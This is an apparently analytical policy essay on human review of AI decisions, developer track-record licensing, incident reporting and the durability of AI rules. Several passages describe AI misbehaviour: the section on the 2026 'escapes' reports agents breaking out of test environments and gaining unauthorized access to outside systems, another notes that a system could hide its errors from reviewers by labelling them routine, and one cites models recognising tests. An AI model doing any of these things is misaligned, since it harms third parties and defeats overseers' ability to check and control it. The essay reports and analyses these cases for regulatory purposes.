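Sampling is a good way to notice that a system is getting worse. In a full day, reviewers would check 720 actions and notice about four errors. If the error rate tripled, they would notice about 13.

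But sampling catches very few individual errors, and if reviewers check the sample afterwards, the errors they catch have already taken effect. Suppose a dangerous failure happens once in 10,000 actions. Reviewers would take 23 days on average to notice one, and about 33 would have occurred by then. Sampling is also weak at finding errors that affect a small group. If the system failed only for people with a rare disease, who account for one action in 1,000, the sample would include fewer than one of their cases a day.

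AI agents are also hard to review because actions that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. An agent might open an account, give it extra permissions and copy a database to it. Reviewers who checked a random 5 percent of individual actions would see all three steps only once in 8,000 cases, so they should sample complete tasks instead.

Having three reviewers check every high-stakes action is much better than having them check a larger random sample. But if the AI system decides which actions are high-stakes, it can keep its worst mistakes away from reviewers by labeling them routine.

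### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

A reviewer who can no longer do the work has little basis for judging whether the AI did it well. The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

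AI may not have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures at the start and 27.2 percent at the end, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI and did not get significantly worse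 without it, but three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies do not settle whether a few months of using AI weakens experienced doctors' skills. The greater danger for an institution is a generation of staff who never learned to work without AI. Neither study tested that, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

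### Where people and AI did better together

The strongest evidence for human review comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial with 4,681 cases at a US agency that must decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, teams of about five social workers could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of decisions about these families and were free to ignore it.

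Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose cases came with the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams were also no more likely than before to investigate families with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching old records and let them focus on what had changed in the family. The largest gains came in complicated cases.

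Grimon and Mills estimate that the social workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because leaving the decision to software was neither legal nor practical. They explain the difference by noting that the score used only past records, while the social workers also knew what the caller had just reported. The social workers could therefore check the score against independent information. A benefits caseworker can check an AI system's summary of a claim in the same way after speaking to the claimant, but not after reading only the summary.

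Evidence from the courts is less encouraging about AI advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial in which a judge received risk scores for randomly chosen defendants. The scores did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but decisions made by the score or a language model alone would have been less accurate than the judge's. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider research, finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

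Breast screening shows how an institution can save time without giving up human review. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, an AI system rated each mammogram and helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read it. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. The follow-up found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists could check by eye.

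A diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an image. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so human review made the result worse on those cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, so the result may depend on the task. A law that requires review everywhere would sometimes reduce accuracy in order to keep people in control. That may be reasonable for a prison sentence, but it needs a stronger justification when it means a patient gets the wrong diagnosis.

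Better warnings can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The warning would fail if the three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

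Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Answering first takes longer, however, and can backfire if the reviewer is much worse at the task than the AI. In *The Flattening*, a student essay based on a simulation, Hatmi (2026) found that forcing low-skilled workers to judge for themselves replaced some good answers with bad ones.

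In the successful cases, the social workers had independent information, the authority to disagree and colleagues to discuss each case with, and the Swedish radiologists spent less time on low-risk scans. The evidence for giving reviewers feedback and regular practice without AI is less direct, because none of these trials tested either separately. But reviewers who never learn how cases turned out can't discover which recommendations to distrust, and those who always work with AI can't tell whether they have lost the skill to judge cases without it.

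### What a regulator could measure

In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) argues that governments should test human oversight and stop relying on it where the tests show it fails. A regulator could test it with a few measures, although an agency could score well on any one of them while reviewing decisions poorly.

| Measure | What might reveal a problem | How it could mislead |
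|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never change a recommendation | The AI may be accurate, or reviewers may change answers at random |
| Detection of planted errors | Reviewers miss many known mistakes | Reviewers may learn to recognize the tests |
| Time spent on each case | Approvals take only a few seconds | A case can stay open on the screen while nobody reads it |
| Performance without AI | Accuracy falls from one year to the next | The cases may have become harder |
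| Drill of the manual fallback | Staff cannot keep essential services going | Managers may choose a quiet day and their best staff |

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses override rates, which are easy to collect, to judge whether human oversight of six welfare systems exists only on paper. But the rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of review. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. One reviewer overrides 50 recommendations, including 40 of the wrong ones. Another overrides 50 at random, catching only two or three of the wrong ones and overturning 47 or 48 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 5 percent, but the second leaves almost all of the errors in place. The regulator therefore needs separate override rates for correct and wrong recommendations.

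Planted errors provide that comparison, because the regulator knows the right answer in advance. Airports have tested screeners this way for decades by inserting fictional weapons into the X-ray images they examine. An agency would need enough planted errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If reviewers caught 60 of 100, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. The agency would also have to make sure that no planted error affected a real person.

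Frequent planted errors may make reviewers more alert than usual, as Wolfe's experiment suggests. That is a good reason to keep planting them permanently, but it also means the test scores may overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. The tests can also be too easy. US airport screeners were already being tested with fictional weapons when undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked in 2015. Regulators should therefore have outsiders design some of the tests and include kinds of failure that the agency has not seen before.

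A drill of the manual fallback tests whether people could take over from the AI system. After arranging protection for anyone who needed an urgent decision, the regulator would switch off the system without notice for a day and count how many cases staff completed and how many they got wrong. If each action took ten minutes by hand, the agency with 600 actions an hour would need 100 people on duty to keep up, even if all of them were competent. The three reviewers in the cheapest workable design could complete only 18 actions an hour, so the agency would have to decide beforehand which services to keep running and where to find more staff.

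## Whether a developer's past record predicts its next system

Under track-record licensing, a regulator would judge a model that nobody has used yet partly by how its developer's earlier models behaved. This works only if their behavior is a reasonable guide to the next model's. A developer's record is good evidence about frequent failures but weak evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason to license developers.

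### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing, and its true chance of failure in each trial is p. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the run. A hundred clean trials therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system fails less than about 3 percent of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million clean trials. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 million.

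Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

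That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars had a death rate similar to that of human drivers, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 percent, which would take 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers on injuries.

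AI developers can gather evidence faster than carmakers, because a popular chatbot can complete three million conversations very quickly. If a failure is common enough to occur in that many conversations, and someone notices it, people can learn a lot about it from the developer's record. For catastrophes, though, each new model release may count as only one trial. A developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe has shown only that the risk per release is below about 14 percent. It would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to show that the risk was below one in 1,000.

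### When the next trial is not like the last

Even these weak conclusions depend on the trials being comparable. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Developers of frontier models constantly change both their systems and how those systems are used.

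A small chance of a new flaw can outweigh a long clean record. Suppose a model's record shows it fails once in a million tasks, and its successor has a 5 percent chance of containing a new flaw that makes it fail once in a thousand. The successor's expected failure rate is then about 51 in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the possible flaw. Another million clean tasks by the old model would hardly change the estimate. Evidence about the new model, or about how often the developer's previous updates introduced flaws, would help more.

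The same model can also become riskier when people use it differently. A model may have an excellent record of answering questions about medicines, but that record contains no trials in which it ordered medicines for patients without asking anyone. Criminals choose the requests they think are most likely to get past a model's safeguards, so their attempts are not a random sample of its use.

A model that recognizes a test can make the record misleading even if nothing else changes. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, so thousands of passed tests were weak evidence of how much the cars polluted on the road. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, although people still did it better.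 Recognizing a test makes it possible for a model to behave differently during it, though the model may not do so.

Strigini's comment also suggests the best answer, which is to use other kinds of evidence as well. He accepts RAND's conclusion for a regulator whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. But a regulator can also examine how a system works, test it in conditions designed to make it fail, and inspect the company that built it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to find out how much it could learn from inspecting a developer.

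### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

The FDA's rules for medical devices date from 1976 and suit devices that seldom change, but medical software companies update their products constantly. In 2017 the agency began a pilot program to test whether it could examine a software company once and then review each of its products more quickly. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the plan as approving products based on how much regulators trusted the manufacturer, which closely resembles track-record licensing.

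FDA staff visited the nine companies in the pilot or met with them remotely, and examined matters such as leadership, risk management, testing and control of software changes. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists 250 possible performance measures in nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version). The agency learned more from measures that showed whether a company's procedures worked over time than from reading the procedures, which supports using records over written safety plans.

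To test the idea, FDA staff prepared mock applications that combined a company appraisal with a shorter product review, and compared them with ordinary reviews of the same products. Brief summaries of a company's appraisal "prompted more questions than they answered", especially among reviewers who had not taken part in an appraisal. The staff concluded that reviewers needed either a simple statement that a company had passed or a detailed account of how. The early appraisals were also too vague to support decisions because the FDA had not set the criteria in advance.

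The agency found that a company appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. It was not ready to identify even low-risk devices that could rely on the appraisal alone. Frontier models are novel by definition, so this is evidence against any scheme that would let a trusted developer skip tests of a new model.

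The pilot was based on the premise that rigorous development processes lead to safe software. It compared two kinds of application but did not check whether companies with better appraisals later had fewer malfunctions, so it did not settle whether good companies make safer products. A licensing agency would need to check this before it could give much weight to an appraisal.

The FDA also lacked the legal powers to run the program. It could not make participants supply more information than existing law required, and it would have needed separate approval under a federal paperwork law to ask ten or more companies the same questions. It had to confine the pilot to one approval route for new types of device, which left few products to study. Any special conditions it set under that route would have applied to similar devices from every manufacturer, including manufacturers it had never appraised.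 The agency concluded that it needed new legislation. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it tried to build a track-record scheme on laws written to approve one product at a time.

### California's permits for self-driving cars

California already makes self-driving vehicle companies earn wider permission in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer them to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the current requirements in April, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets them out. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

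These distances prove very little about safety on their own. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car's crash rate was below about 6,000 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the rate of reported crashes for human drivers at 190 per 100 million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have nearly a 40 percent chance of finishing a stage without a crash. Testing over these distances can reveal an obviously unsafe car, but the state needs other evidence about serious accidents.

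California therefore also requires a safety case, a document that sets out why the company believes its vehicles are safe and the evidence for it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV can bring in outside experts to examine it. A company that wants to make any of seven specified changes, such as raising the level of automation, needs a modified permit, which requires more test miles and an updated safety case. In California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a draft of the rules from January 2026, the extra distance for a car was 25,000 miles, half the original requirement. The draft gave an established company some credit for its record but still required further testing.

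California also had to change what it counted. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning each time a car left self-driving mode, even if the test driver had taken over only as a precaution. A company could improve its figures by telling drivers to intervene less. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency dropped these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably. The industry had lobbied for this change, which also reduces its paperwork, but the old measure did penalize caution. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it counted every test a developer stopped early.

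### The Cruise suspension

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service.

California's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both unsafe performance and misrepresented safety information as grounds for the suspension. *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports that, according to the agency, Cruise at first failed to provide the complete video of a crash. Cruise replied that it had shared the material quickly and without being asked. But in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence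 a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise's record had given some warning. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, the DMV had asked the company to halve its driverless fleet while the agency investigated. That record might have justified closer inspection, but no one could have inferred from it that a car might drag a pedestrian it had already hit. The DMV can now limit the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, so the agency no longer has to choose between a request and a suspension.

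The Cruise case is better evidence about incentives. A $500,000 fine was trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion, but losing the permits stopped its driverless business in California. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service at the end of 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. Other companies could see that an incomplete account of a crash might harm a company's business far more than the crash itself. But the threat of suspension already existed in 2023 and did not stop Cruise from filing a false report. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver, so the company could start rebuilding its record at lower risk.

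### The AI escapes of 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then investigated and found that its own models were responsible. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI as explaining that one of the models was unreleased and that it had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests for a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk (2026).

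Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside contractors and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave the model internet access.

Regulators would not have foreseen these incidents from how the companies' public products had behaved, because the incidents all happened during testing. Ranking the companies would not have helped much either, because three of them had the same kind of failure within a few months, which suggests a weakness in how the whole industry isolates its tests. A shared record of near misses could have been more useful. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the evaluations in which Claude escaped dated back to April. If Anthropic had noticed and reported a breach that spring, a regulator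 could have told every developer to check its test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's logs may have contained an earlier warning. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on that claim. If it is true, an assessor with access to the logs might have prevented the attack, but a regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would not have known about the signs.

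MeriTalk's list of escapes does not include Google. Google may isolate its tests better than the other three companies do, or it may run fewer dangerous tests or search its logs less thoroughly. A regulator cannot tell which of these explains Google's absence from a list of disclosed incidents, so it should not reward Google for that absence until an assessor has examined its tests and logs.

The incidents are also hard to classify. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to terms such as "rogue" because OpenAI had directed the models to score as highly as possible and given them the tools to do it. She thinks people overestimate how well a sealed test environment can contain such a system. This matters for licensing because poor containment would be stronger evidence about a company's next test than a quirk of one model would. When a contractor runs the test environment,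 as in Anthropic's case, the failure belongs on the contractor's record as well as the developer's.

### The first year of SB 53 reporting

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It has so far produced little that outsiders can use, though it should have begun to create the kind of record a licensing agency would need. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous yearly summaries of incident reports, starting in January 2027. The office may learn something about individual developers from the full reports, but the public won't be able to compare developers.

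It is unclear whether the duty to report covered the summer's escapes. CalMatters describes the duty as limited to deaths, injuries and actual catastrophes. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) also lists cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A lawyer could argue that agents that evaded OpenAI's restrictions belong in that category, or that evading a restriction is not the same as deceiving a developer. A company may therefore have no reported incidents because its lawyers interpreted the law narrowly.

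In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but say California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors or advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it. OpenAI now wants a broader law that would make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposed requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

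### Whether honesty gets punished

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents", and accused the company of creating a public nuisance. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements to consumers, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the state seemed to be singling it out over something every major AI lab had identified.

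The state has good reasons to sue a company whose agents attacked someone else, and it would have known about this attack without OpenAI's disclosure because Hugging Face had detected it. But if many of the 80 incidents became known only because OpenAI disclosed them, other developers will notice that those disclosures gave a prosecutor his evidence. Some observers praised OpenAI's disclosure, while David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group that opposes the race to build more powerful AI, said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

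If disclosing an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and delays, and outsiders would discover a hidden incident one time in ten, hiding it would be cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeded $200 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so on these figures a developer would save money by hiding the incident even if it were sure to be caught, unless the discovery also led to lawsuits or lost customers. A legislature could raise the penalty, make discovery more likely, or make disclosure cheaper. If disclosing cost only $5 million, a penalty of just over $50 million would be enough.

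American pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties if the pilot reports within ten days and the violation was neither deliberate nor criminal. The waiver does not cover accidents. An AI licensing agency could offer similar protection for near misses, but its promise would not bind an attorney general or a private plaintiff unless the legislature passed a law to that effect. The protection should also exclude incidents that harm outsiders, or a company could avoid paying its victims by reporting first.

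Even with good incentives, a regulator will hear more about some incidents than others. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems. But if an agent escapes its test environment and damages nothing, only the developer's employees may know. A record that relied on outsiders to discover incidents would leave out most near misses.

### Comparing developers of different sizes

A fair comparison has to account for how much work each developer's systems do. The three developers in this table are hypothetical. The last column gives the highest incident rate consistent with each record at 95 percent confidence.

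| Developer | Agent tasks completed | Incidents | Incidents per billion tasks | Highest plausible rate per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 billion | 40 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Small, with one incident | 100 million | 1 | 10 | 47 |
| Small, with none | 100 million | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The large developer has by far the most incidents, but it is the only one shown to have a low incident rate. The small developer with a clean record could be seven times as dangerous as the large one. Trucking regulators have had the same difficulty. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that most carriers in a federal safety scoring system had too little data for reliable comparisons. An AI regulator would do better to treat a small developer's record as unproven than to rank it.

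Counting tasks would also miss the exposure that mattered in 2026, which came from testing whether models can hack when their usual refusals are reduced. A developer that runs these tests has more chances to cause an incident than one that doesn't. Dividing incidents by hours of dangerous testing would be fairer, provided that every developer had to do a minimum amount of it. Otherwise, companies that did little testing might look safest even though they knew least about their models.

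Developers also differ in how hard they look for escapes. An assessor could measure this by staging harmless escapes and counting how many each developer detects. If one developer detects 80 percent of staged escapes and reports 40 real ones, it has probably had about 50. A developer that detects 20 percent and reports 15 has probably had about 75. These estimates would be too low if real escapes were harder to spot than staged ones, but they would still correct a ranking based on reported escapes, which would favor the developer with weaker monitoring.

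### Testing honesty instead

Supporters of track-record licensing can accept that no record will predict a rare disaster and still defend the scheme, because a record can show whether a company tells the truth and how fast it fixes mistakes. This kind of conduct can be tested with far fewer cases. A regulator needs to know that catastrophes are extremely rare, but it would learn a lot from knowing that a company mishandles fewer than one security alert in 20. If an assessor picked 60 alerts at random and found that the company had investigated and reported all of them properly, the regulator could conclude this by the 3/n rule.

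An assessor can also measure a developer's speed of correction after only a few incidents, by recording how long the developer took to notice each one, whether it found the problem itself, and whether the repair worked when someone tried the same thing again. OpenAI would score badly on detection, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. It would score better on what it published afterwards, unless the court finds that its statements were misleading. A developer that often fails in these ways is unlikely to handle a worse incident well, even if nobody can predict what that incident will be.

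The weakness of this defense is that companies know which incidents could hurt them most. A developer could promptly report a hundred minor failures, earn a reputation for candor, and then conceal the one that would get its license revoked. Cruise submitted a false report about the crash that most threatened its business. Random audits of minor alerts would not show how a company behaves under such pressure, so the regulator would need its own access to the logs for serious incidents. It should also be careful about how it rewards a good record. Fewer routine inspections would be reasonable, because a mistake there would be easy to correct. Permission to release an untested model would be riskier, because it would give a company with a long record of honesty the most to gain from a single lie.

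## Whether the limits would survive competition and lobbying, and whom they would empower

A limit on AI, such as a developer license, works only while the government keeps enforcing it. Each limit costs somebody money, so governments and companies may abandon it once the cost rises. Critics also worry that lasting limits may entrench the companies able to satisfy them and the officials who run them.

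The two problems are related because a rule can survive by benefiting the companies it restricts. From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it never admitted a new major carrier. Most established airlines fought Congress's plan to end the system.

### Why companies drop limits they would like to keep

Suppose two rival banks use AI to decide on loans, and each pays staff to review the decisions. The table shows each bank's annual earnings in millions of dollars.

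| | Bank B keeps the review | Bank B drops the review |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps the review | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| Bank A drops the review | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

The banks do better if both keep the review than if both drop it, because unreviewed mistakes lose them money and customers. But whatever its rival does, a bank earns $20 million more by dropping the review, since it can lend faster and more cheaply. Both therefore drop it and end up with $40 million instead of $60 million.

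A regulator could prevent this with a fine. If inspectors caught half of all violations, any fine above $40 million would make dropping the review unprofitable. The banks might keep the review even without a fine if each could see what the other was doing. A bank that dropped it would gain $20 million in the first year, then lose $20 million in every later year because its rival would have dropped it too.

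Now suppose that better AI raises the profit a company makes by dropping the review while the others keep it, from $80 million to $260 million. The first-year gain is then $200 million, which would take ten years of losses to cancel. The fine would have to exceed $400 million. Governments face the same incentives when they compete for economic growth or military strength, and no higher authority can fine them.

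The example applies only to limits that companies would like to keep if their competitors kept them too. If both banks would earn more without the review, they have no dilemma and will lobby together for repeal. Inspectors and fines don't prevent that lobbying, so the limit needs legislators who will defend it.

Competition also puts more pressure on some sectors than on others. A trading firm or an air force can lose to a faster rival within minutes, but a criminal court has no competitors, so a rule that reserves sentencing for judges should be easier to keep.

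### How expensive a ban on AI could become

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research organization Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times its usual rate. They expect laws against using AI in courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision to create a bottleneck. Automated work would speed up, but work that legally required human supervision would still hold back the economy.

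In one of their models, automation multiplies output by f^((1 − ρ)/ρ). Here f is the share of tasks that nobody can cheaply automate, and ρ is a negative number that is lower when it is harder to make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. If f is 0.1 and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. If the law reserved another tenth of all tasks for people, f would be 0.2 and output would rise only 25-fold, so the ban would reduce potential output by three quarters. These figures are too high for any real economy, because the model assumes unlimited AI work on every automated task. But they show why a ban becomes more expensive as AI takes over more of the other tasks.

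Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that there would be great pressure on governments to lift such bans and on companies to get around them. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they expect cheaper training to make enforcement harder. They think control of AI will probably be more like nuclear arms control than like the strict regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation. They also cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up and repealed the bans.

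They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, though they do not rule it out. To block it, regulation would have to hold across much of the world for decades, but a country that only wants human judges needs much less. If reserving sentencing and similar decisions for humans added a thousandth of all tasks to f, output in the same model would rise 98-fold instead of 100-fold. England's bans were also harder to enforce than a rule reserving decisions for humans, because they tried to keep machines from foreigners who could pay for them.

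### Limits that lasted

Several restrictions on valuable or powerful technologies have survived for decades.

| Limit | How well it held | What helped or hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons (treaty in force since 1970) | Nine countries have them; in 1963 President Kennedy feared up to 25 by the 1970s | Bomb material is hard to make, inspectors check civilian plants, and allies offer protection |
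| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer (treaty of 1987) | Production of the main ones has almost ended | Substitutes were available, and members restricted trade with outsiders |
| Biological weapons (treaty in force since 1975) | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge program | The treaty provides for no inspectors |
| Civilian supersonic flight over US land (rule of 1973) | It held for over 50 years, until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 | Everyone below can hear a breach, and airlines lost little business |

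In these cases, whether others could detect a breach and respond to it mattered more than how much there was to gain from one. Nuclear weapons offer an enormous military advantage, yet most countries that could have built them chose not to. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical had been rising for several years. Air-monitoring stations helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

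A cap on the size of training runs has some of the same advantages as nuclear controls, because large runs need scarce chips. Rules on how people use AI are harder to enforce because there is no equivalent of the air-monitoring stations that detect nuclear tests. A government that wanted human review to last would have to create a way to check it, for example by planting errors for reviewers to find and publishing how many each agency caught. Allowing other uses of AI would also help the limits last. A hospital is more likely to accept a ban on automated diagnosis if it can still use AI to schedule patients and write up notes.

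### Delay in Europe

Legislators and companies have already retreated from several AI limits. They can repeal a rule, delay it, narrow it, or leave it unenforced.

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect hiring and lending. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The change took effect on July 27, six days before the duties would have begun. They now start on December 2, 2027, except for AI in products such as toys and medical devices, where they start on August 2, 2028.

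Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the official reasons for the delay were late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen denied the EU was backing down. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich called the old deadline practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*.

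Companies had also lobbied for relief. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) cites campaigners who found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent were with nongovernmental organizations. Those figures measure access and don't show what changed anyone's mind. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, dismisses the changes as more cosmetic than real, so critics of the Act did not get everything they wanted either.

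For some systems the delay may be permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. Every month of delay exempts more systems and gives companies a reason to release their riskiest products before the duties begin. If the standards are late again, though, companies can't count on more time, because the new deadlines are fixed and postponing them would need another law.

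### Repeal and replacement in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act* reports that legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after AI companies and the governor, Jared Polis, objected that it went too far. Then Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that starts in January 2027.

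Under the law replacing Colorado's AI Act, companies will no longer have to assess the impact of their systems or maintain a risk-management program, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. They must still tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) adds that companies must explain a refusal within 30 days and that consumers can ask for review by a trained person with authority to overrule the system. Each violation carries a fine of up to $20,000.

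The new law is tougher in a few respects. It has no exemption for small businesses, and companies can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination onto each other. But it excludes tools that only summarize or route information for a human reviewer. If a caseworker reads only an AI summary, that summary may determine the outcome, yet the law might not apply.

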